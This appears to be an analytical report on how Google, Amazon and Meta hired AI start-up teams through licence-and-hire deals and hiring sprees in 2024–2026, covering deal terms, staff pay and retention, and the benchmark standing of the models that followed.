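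Jeff Wang, Windsurf's head of business, became interim chief executive of the company, which had about 200 employees and a working product but no longer had its founders. He first spoke with Cognition, the start-up behind a coding agent called Devin, after five o'clock that Friday. The two companies negotiated through the weekend and signed on the morning of Monday, 14 July. Cognition bought Windsurf's product, brand, customers, intellectual property and remaining organization, while Google kept its licence.

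### The staff Google did not hire

Google's $2.4 billion Windsurf deal covered both licence fees and pay, according to ETCentric's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf Following Google Licensing Deal*. About half went to Windsurf's investors and half to the people who moved to Google, including a large share for the two founders, according to press accounts. Many employees who didn't move initially received nothing, after two months of expecting a payout from OpenAI.

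Start-up employees usually earn, or "vest", their shares over about four years, and earn none until they have stayed for one year. Suppose a Windsurf engineer had been promised 0.05 percent of the company and had worked there for eight months. A $3 billion sale would have valued the full grant at $1.5 million, and buyers often speed up vesting, so the engineer could have hoped for much of that sum. But Google did not buy the company, and the engineer would still have had no vested shares at the time of its deal.

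The day after the deal, Walker asked whether ordinary employees had lost out and answered "Maybe!" Two days later, Cognition's purchase of Windsurf gave every employee equity and sped up vesting, so people who had little to show for their shares on Friday now had a stake in a sale.

About three weeks after buying Windsurf, Cognition laid off 30 of its employees and offered the remaining 200 or so a buyout worth nine months' salary, according to press reports. Those who stayed would have to work very long weeks. Cognition may have valued Windsurf's product and customers more than its staff, the opposite of Google's choice.

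Google's deals with Character.AI and Windsurf show that the form of the contract does not determine how a buyer treats the remaining staff. In both deals, Google took a non-exclusive licence and hired a minority of the employees. At Character.AI, the payment reached everyone who held vested shares, and staff kept earning at the same share price. The Windsurf payment did not reach all vested shareholders, and employees depended on a second buyer appearing over a weekend.

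The dispute matters for how new teams form because start-ups ask people to accept lower pay in return for shares. Employees used to be able to assume that a large company that wanted the founders would have to buy everyone's shares. After Windsurf, a cautious recruit would value those shares less. Suppose a grant would bring $1 million in an ordinary sale and nothing in a license-and-hire deal. If the recruit thinks the two are equally likely, the grant's expected value in a successful exit is $500,000. The start-up must make up the difference in salary or write a contract that treats the founders' departure as a sale. Reactions to the deal show that many people in Silicon Valley thought it broke an understanding with employees, but there is little public evidence on how much contracts have changed.

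### From the hire to a product

Google launched Antigravity on 18 November 2025, the same day as Gemini 3 Pro and just over four months after the Windsurf deal. Antigravity is a code editor in which agents plan, write and test software while the programmer supervises them. Mohan helped introduce the product.

Several things probably helped the team build Antigravity so quickly. The team had built the same kind of product before, Google's licence left the engineers free to reuse their earlier work, and Antigravity, like Windsurf, was built on the public code of Microsoft's VS Code editor. This fits the prediction that a team will start faster if it arrives together and with rights to its code. But there is no comparable group of engineers whom Google hired one by one, without a licence, so it is unclear how much time those advantages saved.

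At launch, Antigravity could also run models from other developers, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team could therefore make a good coding product without being able to train a frontier model, and the Windsurf recruits did not have to train one.

Google took longer to do well in independent tests of coding agents. Artificial Analysis, which rates each model together with the tool that runs it, noted in October 2026 that Google had historically done poorly on them. That month, Gemini 4 Carbon in Antigravity's command-line version came second with 59 points, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code with 62. In November, Gemini 4 Neon in Antigravity scored 59, against 58 for both Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Gemini 4 Neon cost $6.86 per task, about half as much as Opus 5.5.

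These scores do not show that Google overtook Anthropic between October and November. Opus 5.5 and Carbon scored about four points lower in the November comparison than in the October one, so the scale seems to have changed. A one-point lead is also too small to mean much. Within the November comparison, Neon scored three or four points higher than Carbon in the same tool, so that difference must come from the model or its settings. Finding out what the Windsurf group contributed would require testing the same Gemini model in Antigravity and in a rival's tool.

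Cognition, which bought the rest of Windsurf, offered Devin to programmers who already used Windsurf's editor, and Sacra reports that Cognition later won larger contracts with businesses. In October 2025, three and a half months after the purchase, Cognition released its coding model SWE-1.5 inside Windsurf. It trained the model on top of an open one, which was also quicker than starting from scratch. Windsurf survived the loss of its founders, but it had help from Cognition's engineers, and its previous staff had already built a working product.

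| Starting point | Result | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Google rehires Shazeer, August 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 8 |
| Google hires Windsurf's leaders, July 2025 | Antigravity, November 2025 | 4 |
| Google hires Windsurf's leaders, July 2025 | Antigravity about level with Claude Code, November 2026 | 16 |
| Cognition buys Windsurf, July 2025 | SWE-1.5, October 2025 | 3.5 |
| Microsoft hires Inflection's staff, March 2024 | MAI-Base-2, October 2026 | 31 |

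Only the bottom row of the table is a mobilization time. Google had begun building a frontier team years before either deal, and work on Gemini 2.5 Pro did not start when Shazeer arrived. The four months to Antigravity show how quickly an experienced product team can work when someone else supplies the model, the servers and the customers.

Google already had the data, chips and training software, and people who could run them together, so a new hire could try an idea on an existing model within weeks, and a useful result could go into the next release. An expert is probably worth more to a company in that position than to one still building its training stack. This helps to explain why Google, which was already near the front, paid more than four times as much for Character.AI's licence and a quarter of its staff as Microsoft reportedly paid for nearly all of Inflection's staff.

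## Amazon's deals with Adept and Covariant

Amazon began in a position more like Microsoft's than Google's, with a huge cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), but no model near the top. In 2023 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, set up an organization called AGI to build large models. He put it under Rohit Prasad, who had long run the voice assistant Alexa, according to 李's *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型”*, a Chinese summary of Business Insider reporting. In the summer of 2024 Amazon brought in two respected start-up teams through license-and-hire deals. Two years later it was still behind and was closing the laboratory it had built around one of those teams.

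### Two deals in nine weeks

Adept, a San Francisco start-up, trained models to operate ordinary software for users. It had raised more than $410 million and was valued at over $1 billion when its chief executive, David Luan, left for Amazon with several co-founders and employees on 28 June 2024. Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024) compared the move to Microsoft's deal with Inflection three months earlier. Amazon hired about two thirds of Adept's staff, according to *Amazon Onboards Adept*, and the rest carried on under a new chief executive.

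Maginative's *Amazon Hires Adept AI Founders, Licenses Their Tech* reproduces Prasad's memo telling his staff about the deal. Amazon licensed Adept's agent technology, its multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) and a few datasets. According to GeekWire, the licence was non-exclusive and Luan would report to Prasad.

Covariant made AI for warehouse robots. On 30 August Amazon announced that it was hiring three of the founders, Pieter Abbeel, Peter Chen and Rocky Duan, along with about a quarter of the employees. All three had been researchers at OpenAI, according to GeekWire. Amazon again took a non-exclusive licence, to Covariant's robotics models, and Covariant also stayed in business. Amazon bought neither company, though some later press accounts call both deals acquisitions. When Amazon announced the deals, it did not disclose what it paid.

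Neither team went to Amazon to run its main language model. Prasad's memo praised the Adept group's experience in training large models, but he expected the licence to speed up work on agents. According to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon hires founders of AI robotics startup Covariant* (2024), the Covariant group joined Fulfillment Technologies & Robotics, Amazon's warehouse automation division. This was a sensible place for them because Amazon had more than 750,000 robots in its warehouses at the time.

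### The agents laboratory

In December 2024 Amazon opened its AGI Lab in San Francisco under Luan, with several dozen people from Adept. At its peak the lab had about 80 people. Its main product was Nova Act, a model and service for building agents that fill out forms, extract data and click through sites in a web browser.

By December 2025, 17 months after the Adept deal, Amazon was selling Nova Act to AWS customers. Amazon (2025) reported 90 percent reliability on browser tasks that early customers had automated. A failure rate of one in ten is acceptable for some office work. The figure comes from Amazon's own customers and workflows, so it can't be compared with the scores of rival agents.

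Luan left in February 2026. According to GeekWire, more than a dozen of the Adept hires, including Luan, had left by the time Amazon closed the San Francisco site in July during wider layoffs in the AGI organization. Amazon continued to sell Nova Act. A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Amazon Cuts AGI Jobs While AI Spending Keeps Climbing* described the layoffs as a way to focus on the work that mattered most to customers.

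The laboratory therefore did the work Amazon had set it up to do, but Amazon then no longer wanted a separate laboratory for that work. The deal failed within about two years as a way to get a lasting research team. Too little is public about why people left to say whether Amazon could have kept them.

### Nova's place in the rankings

Amazon introduced its Nova models in December 2024 at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference. Amazon (2024) advertised their "frontier intelligence". That same week, however, Jassy said that many of the company's own developers were using Anthropic's Claude, along with models from Meta, Mistral and Amazon itself (Fortune, 2024). The launch came only five months after the Adept deal, so the people hired from Adept had little time to influence the design.

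Amazon released Nova Premier, the largest model of the first Nova generation, on 30 April 2025. It was not a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model in 2024, but Amazon's flagship lacked this ability until Nova 2 in December 2025.

*Amazon Steps Forward* reports that Nova Premier scored 32 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index at that time, while Nova 2 Pro scored 42 without reasoning and 62 with medium reasoning. The leader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 73. Amazon had improved by 30 points in under eight months, and 20 of those points came from switching reasoning on. The results of Amazon's own tests were more favorable, with Nova 2 Pro matching or beating Gemini 3 Pro on eight of 16 benchmarks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ten of 16.

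These scores can't be compared with scores from 2026 because Artificial Analysis has changed the tests. On a later version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Nova 2.0 Pro Preview (Non-reasoning)* estimates the model at 10 points, down from 42.

Nova 2 did not reach the top. In June 2026 Peter DeSantis, who by then ran Amazon's AI work, said that the company's models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the most demanding work. He hoped Amazon would be among the leaders within a year, according to The Next Web's *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic*. Nova 2 still had about 50,000 customers.

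### A roboticist takes over the base model

On 17 December 2025, two weeks after the Nova 2 launch, Jassy had combined the AGI organization with the custom chip and quantum computing teams and put DeSantis, who previously ran AWS infrastructure, in charge of all three. Prasad left at the end of the year. In a memo published by Amazon, Jassy gave Abbeel the frontier model research team, which he defined as "the team that builds the base model".

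Abbeel had come to Amazon to work on robots, and Fortune (2025) described his position before the change as distinguished scientist in robotics. Amazon had therefore hired the person it now trusted with its most important model through the deal least related to language models.

Abbeel's group soon received most of the resources. According to *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Business Insider, Amazon stopped developing Nova Premier, Nova Omni, the video generator Reel and the image generator Canvas in July 2026. Existing customers could keep using them. Amazon had announced the latest Omni model less than eight months earlier. It moved engineers and computing power to a single new model, which the group was to finish by the next re:Invent.

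### Ergo

The group met that deadline. On 1 December 2026 Amazon dropped the Nova name and released Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter open-weight model for programming and agents. Amazon (2026) compared it with seven other open-weight models and five closed ones on twelve tests. The table shows half of the tests.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | GPT-5.5 (previous generation) | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
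|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA (office tasks) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 47.3 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| DeepSWE (software) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's own software test) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 55.3 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 13.1 | 65.2 | 58.3 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (harder software tasks) | 31.5 | 29.3 | 9.3 | 62.3 | 65.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 6.3 | 61.2 | 67.9 |

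Ergo is level with the best closed models in the first two rows, and the first row comes from an independent leaderboard. On the harder tests at the bottom, it scores at most half as much as those models. It beats GPT-5.5 on all twelve tests, often by a wide margin.

As Amazon says, Ergo ranks first or second among open-weight models on all twelve coding tests the company reports. It ranks first on only four, three of which Amazon wrote itself. Amazon kept the tasks in those three tests out of the training data, but a laboratory's private tests still tend to resemble the work it trains its models to do. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on eight of the nine public tests.

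Ergo looks less impressive in an outside ranking. It scored 1,108 on the Agent Arena Index, placing fourth among open models and 32nd overall, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026). It led the next American open model, Inkling 2 Small, by only four points. Mike Gualtieri of the research firm Forrester told Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, that Ergo keeps Amazon in the competition but "doesn't leapfrog anyone".

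Amazon has narrowed the gap but not closed it. GPT-5.5 was available by June 2026, and both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were out by October. Ergo's overall level is between those two generations, so it lags by at least two months and possibly six or more. It is too early to call Amazon a real contender based on one model that is four days old.

If Ergo counts as close to the frontier, which is generous, Amazon's mobilization time is 29 months from the Adept deal, 27 from the Covariant deal, or a little under 12 from the reorganization. Microsoft's figures for MAI-Base-2 were 31 months from the hiring and 12 from the contract change. These similar figures suggest that a company takes about a year to produce a respectable large model after it decides to back one team fully. But these are only two cases, and neither team started from nothing. Abbeel, for example, took over a group that had already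 built the Nova models.

### Why two good teams did not make the difference sooner

The best-supported explanation is that Amazon gave the teams other work. Its announcements show that it assigned one group to build browser agents and the other to work on its warehouses. Until December 2025, the deals therefore barely tested whether a hired team can produce a frontier model. Ergo is a better test, but Amazon credits it only to "Amazon Frontier Model Research", so outsiders can't tell how many of its makers came from Covariant or Adept.

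The size of the teams probably mattered less. Both were small beside the organization they joined. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Langford, Shah and colleagues, 2025) lists its many co-authors by first name, with twenty names from Aaron to Aishwarya. A few dozen newcomers could not have changed the habits of such a large group by numbers alone. They might have changed them if they had been given authority, since Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough compute can pretrain a good model. Abbeel got that authority 16 months after he arrived. Luan's laboratory was in charge of agents, and there is no sign that he ever controlled the base model.

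Working inside a large company may also have slowed the work, though the evidence for this is thinner. Amazon had spread its effort over text, speech, image and video models, a customization service and an agent service. In July 2026 it decided to stop developing most of the flagship models while still supporting the two services and some smaller models, which suggests that its managers thought the effort was too scattered. 李 reports that several employees were unsure where the Nova products were heading. Claims that bureaucracy drove out Luan or the other Adept hires are conjecture.

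Amazon as a whole was not short of compute. It expected to spend $220 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it for data centres. Amazon has not published how much compute its own researchers received, but they had to compete with paying customers, because Amazon could not rent out the chips it kept for Nova. In April 2026, for example, it agreed to give Anthropic access to up to five gigawatts of its Trainium chips, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. The July decision to move computing power from the Nova models to Abbeel's group is consistent with a shortage inside the company, though a manager might make the same choice simply to concentrate good engineers.

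No public measurement supports the related idea that Amazon's chips held its researchers back because they had to use Trainium while others used Nvidia's processors. Anthropic relies on Trainium on a very large scale and makes some of the best models in the world. Amazon's researchers also didn't depend entirely on Trainium, since Herrera reports that they post-trained Ergo on a mixture of chips.

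Amazon also relies on Anthropic, to which it has committed up to $33 billion. A gain on its stake added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Amazon's customers could already get excellent models without Nova. The three highest scorers on Bedrock, the AWS service that offers many developers' models, are two Claude models and one from OpenAI, according to Artificial Analysis' *Amazon Bedrock*. Being late was therefore less risky for Amazon than for a company with nothing else to sell.

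The incentive is well documented, but its effect on Nova is conjecture. Microsoft had signed a contract that limited what it could train, but Amazon is not publicly known to have had such a limit. Google has also pledged up to $40 billion to Anthropic, and it kept building Gemini models that reached first place. The difference may be that Google already had a frontier team when it made the pledge, whereas Amazon could rent out a partner's models while it was still trying to assemble a team.

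## Whom Meta hired in 2025, at what price, and who stayed

Pieter Abbeel worked at Amazon for 16 months before the company put him in charge of its base model. Meta spent far more to hire its recruits, and put them in charge of its main model almost as soon as they arrived in the summer of 2025.

Meta had been a leading developer of open models since 2023, but Llama 4, released in April 2025, did worse than expected. Critics accused Meta of publishing misleading benchmark figures (Fortune, 2025). An executive denied that the company had trained the models on test questions (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*). Notebookcheck reports that Meta repeatedly delayed Behemoth, the largest version, then dropped it after disappointing tests. Meta also had no reasoning model, unlike OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and several important Llama researchers had left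 for competitors.

Meta was hardly short of computing power. It planned capital spending of $64 billion to $72 billion in 2025, up from $28 billion in 2023. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, decided to replace the team, and reportedly picked the new members himself, according to Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?*

### From Scale AI to the hiring pause

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, valuing the company at about $29 billion. Scale uses a large force of contractors to label training data for AI developers. Its co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, then 28, became Meta's first chief AI officer. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) treats the investment as a way to get Wang and the best people from Scale's safety and evaluation laboratory. The deal resembles an acqui-hire, except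 that Meta bought less than half the company, in non-voting shares.

Wang's company, Scale, sold data to frontier laboratories and did not compete with them, so he had an unusual view of what they were buying. In his memo to staff, Zuckerberg credited Scale with helping to develop almost all the leading models.

Meta also approached start-ups about acquiring them, including Safe Superintelligence (founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever), Thinking Machines Lab (founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati) and the AI search company Perplexity. Fortune reports that Safe Superintelligence and Perplexity rebuffed Meta, while Peters reports in *Mark Zuckerberg announces his AI ‘superintelligence’ super-group* that none of the talks reached a formal offer. Both accounts can be true, since a founder can turn down an approach before receiving a formal offer.

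After Safe Superintelligence refused to sell to Meta, Meta hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross. It also hired Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, who ran the venture fund NFDG with Gross. SiliconANGLE (2025) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Meta offered to buy out some of the fund's investors and take up to 49 percent of its holdings. The fund owned part of Safe Superintelligence, so the deal could have given Meta an indirect stake in the company. Meta would not have received inside information from the fund's companies.

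Meta hired most of the researchers individually. It signed four from OpenAI on Friday 27 June, according to *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* (Gurman and Wagner, 2025). The following Monday Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, which combined the existing AI teams with a new laboratory for the next generation of models. Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on foundation models, joined in July. More than a dozen former OpenAI employees had joined in the two months to late July, according to Fortune (2025).

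In August, Meta paused hiring across the division, except for roles it considered critical. An internal memo attributed the pause to budget planning for 2026 after a year of fast growth, according to The Verge's *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*. The main hiring spree so lasted under three months, though Meta continued to recruit well-known individuals afterwards.

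### The eleven in Zuckerberg's memo

Zuckerberg named eleven recruits in his memo of 30 June, besides Wang and Friedman.

| Recruit | Previous employer | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | reinforcement learning for reasoning models |
| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI | voice, post-training of multimodal models |
| Huiwen Chang | OpenAI | image generation |
| Ji Lin | OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o3 and software for reasoning |
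| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | post-training, small and reasoning models |
| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI | perception, multimodal models |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | ChatGPT, GPT-4, synthetic data |
| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind | pretraining and reasoning for Gemini |
| Pei Sun | Google DeepMind | post-training, coding and reasoning for Gemini |
| Joel Pobar | Anthropic | inference (running finished models efficiently) |
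| Johan Schalkwyk | Sesame | voice assistants |

Between them, they had worked on nearly every stage of building a large model, from synthetic data and pretraining to running the finished product, so Meta did not need to wait for new hires to learn missing skills.

Many of the hires had already worked on the same models. According to the memo, five of the seven from OpenAI had contributed to GPT-4o and four to the reasoning model o3. Rae, Sun and Yu had all worked on Gemini. This makes Meta's hiring spree a less clean test of the theory that teams work better when they arrive together, because Meta reassembled parts of existing teams even though it signed people individually. It could not bring over their code, since a hiring spree doesn't include a licence.

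The new laboratory, later named TBD Lab (for "to be determined"), stayed small. Wccftech describes a leaked, unconfirmed list of 44 people in Meta Superintelligence Labs, with 40 percent from OpenAI, 20 percent from Google DeepMind and 15 percent from Scale. A January 2026 organization chart in Mann and Huang's *Meta Superintelligence Labs* shows more than 60 leaders and researchers across the division, almost 30 of whom reported directly to Wang. Zuckerberg wanted a "small talent-dense effort" and expected it to reach the frontier "in the next year or so".

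### Confirmed, reported and disputed pay

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, started the argument about $100 million offers by claiming that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of that size and even more in yearly pay, as quoted in Windows Central's *Mark Zuckerberg’s strategy*. He added that none of his best people had accepted at that point. By the end of June, seven OpenAI researchers had accepted offers from Meta.

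凤凰网's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业* (2026) reports that Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said in leaked internal remarks that a few leaders could receive $100 million in total across several kinds of pay, but that nobody received it as a signing bonus. It also cites a *Wired* report of packages worth up to $300 million over four years, with $100 million in the first. If *Wired* was right, people could have spoken accurately of a "$100 million offer" even if nobody got a signing bonus that large.

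| Amount | For whom or what | Origin of the figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14.3 billion | 49 percent of Scale AI | the investment itself | undisputed |
| $100 million in total pay | a few leaders | leaked remarks from Meta | Meta's own account |
| $100 million signing bonus | OpenAI staff | Altman | Meta denies it |
| up to $300 million over four years | some researchers | *Wired* | unconfirmed |
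| $200 million | Ruoming Pang | press reports | unconfirmed |
| up to $1.5 billion over six years | Andrew Tulloch | *Wall Street Journal* | Meta rejects it |

The largest figure, $1.5 billion, concerns Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab who had earlier spent 11 years at Meta. It includes every bonus and share award at full payout. Stone called it "inaccurate and ridiculous", according to TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*. Tulloch turned Meta down at first and joined in October 2025. The figure is at most the ceiling of the offer he refused, and nobody has disclosed what he accepted.

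Even the unconfirmed sums are small compared with Meta's capital spending, which includes its data centres. The package *Wired* reported, $300 million over four years, averages $75 million a year. By late July Meta had raised the bottom of its 2025 capital spending forecast to $66 billion, Gizmodo reports, and the middle of the new range is $69 billion. At that midpoint, one such package costs about 0.1 percent of a year's capital spending, or what Meta would spend in nine or ten hours. Eleven of them would cost $825 million a year, or 1.2 percent.

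As with Google's payment for Shazeer, a small gain in efficiency could cover the cost of the recruits. Making Meta's computers 1.2 percent more useful would be enough if all the spending benefited the new models, but the data centres also serve Facebook, Instagram and advertising. If only a tenth of the spending benefited the new models, the recruits would have to improve the results by 12 percent. Even that seems achievable for a group that can choose a better model design or avoid a failed training run.

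A company with this much hardware can therefore sensibly pay $75 million a year for someone only slightly better than the next candidate, so large offers are weak evidence that talent is scarce.

Meta's $14.3 billion investment in Scale equaled about a fifth of a year's capital spending, and was more than four times the combined four-year value of eleven of the packages *Wired* reported. It also bought Meta almost half of a working company, so the full amount is not the price of Wang alone.

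### How competitors answered

According to press reports, OpenAI told its researchers in June 2025 that it was revising their pay, and in August it promised special bonuses to many researchers and engineers. In December it dropped a rule that made new employees wait six months before any of their shares vested.

A bonus paid out over two years gives someone a reason to stay, while faster vesting mostly helps with recruitment and reduces what people forfeit by leaving. A new researcher who is granted $4 million in shares over four years and quits after five months would leave with nothing under the old rule and about $417,000 under the new one. A laboratory that expects competitors to contact its new recruits within weeks might still prefer the new rule, because people are more willing to accept an offer if they won't lose all their shares when the job doesn't work out.

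The Decoder reports that some recruits also returned to OpenAI after only a few weeks at Meta. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, threatened to go back to OpenAI and signed the paperwork. Meta then gave him the title of chief AI scientist, according to four people who knew about it. When Zuckerberg announced the title in late July, he wrote that Zhao had been the lead scientist "from day one" and that Meta was only formalizing his role. Stone later made a similar point, but it does not contradict the report that Zhao nearly left.

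If the *Financial Times* account is right, Meta kept him by giving him authority as well as money. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) finds that top researchers also care about computing power, influence over what a company builds, and freedom to choose their methods. A competitor can match a salary more easily than it can offer the top scientific post.

### Early exits and older staff

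By late August 2025, Business Insider had counted at least eight departures from the new division in under two months, and headlines described an exodus. According to TipRanks' summary of that count, most of the eight were veterans who had helped build Meta's AI infrastructure, and some were new recruits. Meta replied that some attrition was normal in an organization of that size.

The Verge found that only one member of the new laboratory, TBD Lab, had left: Ethan Knight. Two others named in reports of departures, Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal, had apparently never started there. None of the three was among the eleven people named in Zuckerberg's memo.

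The veterans' departures could still have hurt Meta. New researchers depend on people who know how the company's clusters, data systems and internal tools work, and Meta was losing some of those people just as the newcomers arrived. Notebookcheck reports friction between the two groups, and pay is one likely cause. According to 凤凰网, Meta's AI engineers reportedly earned between $186,000 and $3.2 million a year, so the average package reported by *Wired* was more than 23 times the top of that range.

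Repeated restructuring did not help. In August Meta split the division into four groups, then the latest of several changes within six months, according to Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring*. Wang kept TBD Lab and the large language models. In March 2026 Zuckerberg added an Applied AI unit, which drew engineers from elsewhere in the company. Weiss reports that some of them found the work of collecting data mind-numbing.

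A wave of resignations followed in August 2026, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. One engineer who had decided to quit amid low morale agreed to stay until the end of the year, after managers hinted at a new share award that could exceed $1 million.

Part of the problem may have been that old share awards were running out. Meta's shares cost around $200 in March 2022 and March 2023, so awards from those years contained many shares. Suppose an engineer received 2,000 shares then, worth $400,000, and the price later tripled, making them worth $1.2 million. Once they had all vested, a new $400,000 award would contain only 667 shares, and the engineer's income from shares would fall by two thirds. People in that position have less reason to stay, and they can see what the newcomers earn.

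### Who had left by the end of 2026

The best-known recruits began leaving after about a year.

| Recruit | Arrived | Left | Approximate stay | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoming Pang | July 2025 | February 2026 | 7 months | OpenAI |
| Jiahui Yu | June 2025 | August 2026 | 14 months | his own start-up |
| Andrew Tulloch | October 2025 | September 2026 | 11 months | reportedly Anthropic |
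| Virtue AI group | June 2026 | October 2026 | just over 3 months | Meta dismissed them |

Yu had led the team working on models that handle images, sound and video. He announced that he wanted to work full time on something that he considered vital to humanity's future and that few people were exploring, but he did not say what. Tulloch delayed his departure until Meta had launched its Muse assistant, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). His reasons for leaving are unknown.

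In spring 2026 Meta hired five more founding members of Thinking Machines Lab, according to TNW, and in August it hired Luke Metz. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024 and returned to OpenAI early in 2026. Someone who changes laboratories twice in a year brings recent knowledge of how other laboratories work, but may not stay long enough to finish a model.

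Meta's arrangement with Virtue AI, a start-up specializing in AI safety and security that had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI, failed fastest. Meta hired a group from Virtue in late June 2026 and was letting them go by 2 October. The Korean report *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속* (전, 2026) lists the co-founders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo among those hired. Stone blamed clashing work styles and said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned", according to *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026).

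Virtue is a small example of how a team hired together may still not be able to start at once. Although its members already knew how to work together, Meta's account is that they could not work with the company. The case is weak evidence about model training, however, because the group was there for safety work.

At most ten of the eleven people listed in Zuckerberg's memo were still at Meta in early December 2026, because Yu has publicly announced his departure. The number may be lower, since researchers can leave without an announcement. Pang was not on the list, so his exit does not change the count, although 凤凰网 mentions it alongside Yu's when discussing the eleven.

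Broader totals do not give a retention rate either. Keenable's *Meta pulled 19 of 46 tracked frontier-lab researchers*, an automatically compiled record of press reports, lists 19 researchers who joined Meta from other leading laboratories between January 2025 and August 2026, and seven who left Meta for those laboratories. It does not show which of the seven were new recruits and which were veterans, and it leaves out anyone who, like Yu, quit to start a company.

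If ten did stay, Meta kept about 90 percent of the group for 17 months, which is much better than the headlines suggested. Amazon, by comparison, lost more than a dozen of its several dozen Adept recruits within about two years. Yu and Tulloch stayed long enough to work on the new laboratory's first models. Their departures can't explain how quickly Meta built those models, but they could affect whether it keeps up over the next generations of models.

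## What Meta's new laboratory produced and how quickly

Meta is the clearest test so far of how quickly a company can catch up by hiring, because it already owned a great deal of computing power, no known contract limited what it could train, and it gave its recruits control of the main model almost immediately. The new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 and the larger Muse Wonder six months later.

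Meta's own test results call for some caution. Kahn (2026) reports in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that the company later admitted it had raised Llama 4's published scores by using specialized versions it never released. Independent results are better evidence, and most come from Artificial Analysis, which often had access to the models before their release.

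### Muse Spark and the rebuilt stack

*Introducing Muse Spark* (Meta, 2026) describes nine months of work on Meta's pretraining stack. The team changed the model architecture, the optimization method (how training adjusts the parameters) and the selection of data. Social Media Today reports that Meta called this its fastest development cycle yet. Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model and its first major model with private weights. Meta deliberately kept it small to check the new stack before training anything larger.

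Meta claimed that the new stack could match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the training compute. To measure this, the team trained a series of small models and used the results to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from compute. It then compared how much compute each method needed to reach the same performance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's error equals A × C^(−0.1), where C is compute and A depends on the training method. Ten times as much compute then reduces the error by about 21 percent. A new method that lowers A by 21 percent achieves the same reduction with no extra compute, so its developer can truthfully claim a tenfold saving in compute, which sounds more dramatic than the equivalent 21 percent reduction in error.

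Meta's figure covers only pretraining, and the trend in small models may not continue at larger sizes. Readers also cannot tell from the figure how much compute Muse Spark itself used. Meta added that its method was much more efficient than the leading base models "available for comparison". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the base models behind their flagships, so the comparison probably left out the strongest competitors.

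Muse Spark came fourth on the Intelligence Index with 52 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). *Life After Llama* reports scores of 57 for both Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and 53 for Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 at its release. Part of that 34-point gain probably came from adding reasoning, which raised the score of Amazon's Nova 2 Pro by 20 points on an earlier version of the index.

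The new model was weaker at practical work. It scored 47 on a coding index, ten points below GPT-5.4. On GDPval-AA, which tests models on office tasks and rates them the way chess players are rated, it scored 1,427 against GPT-5.4's 1,676. Meta acknowledged gaps in coding and in long, multi-step tasks. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, Muse Spark scored 42.5 while its competitors scored about 76, according to daily.dev.

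Meta itself reported several of the model's best results, including first place on HealthBench Hard, a medical test, and 58 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The model scored 58 percent in a "contemplating" mode, in which several copies of it work on a problem in parallel. Artificial Analysis measured 39.9 percent on the same exam in the ordinary reasoning mode.

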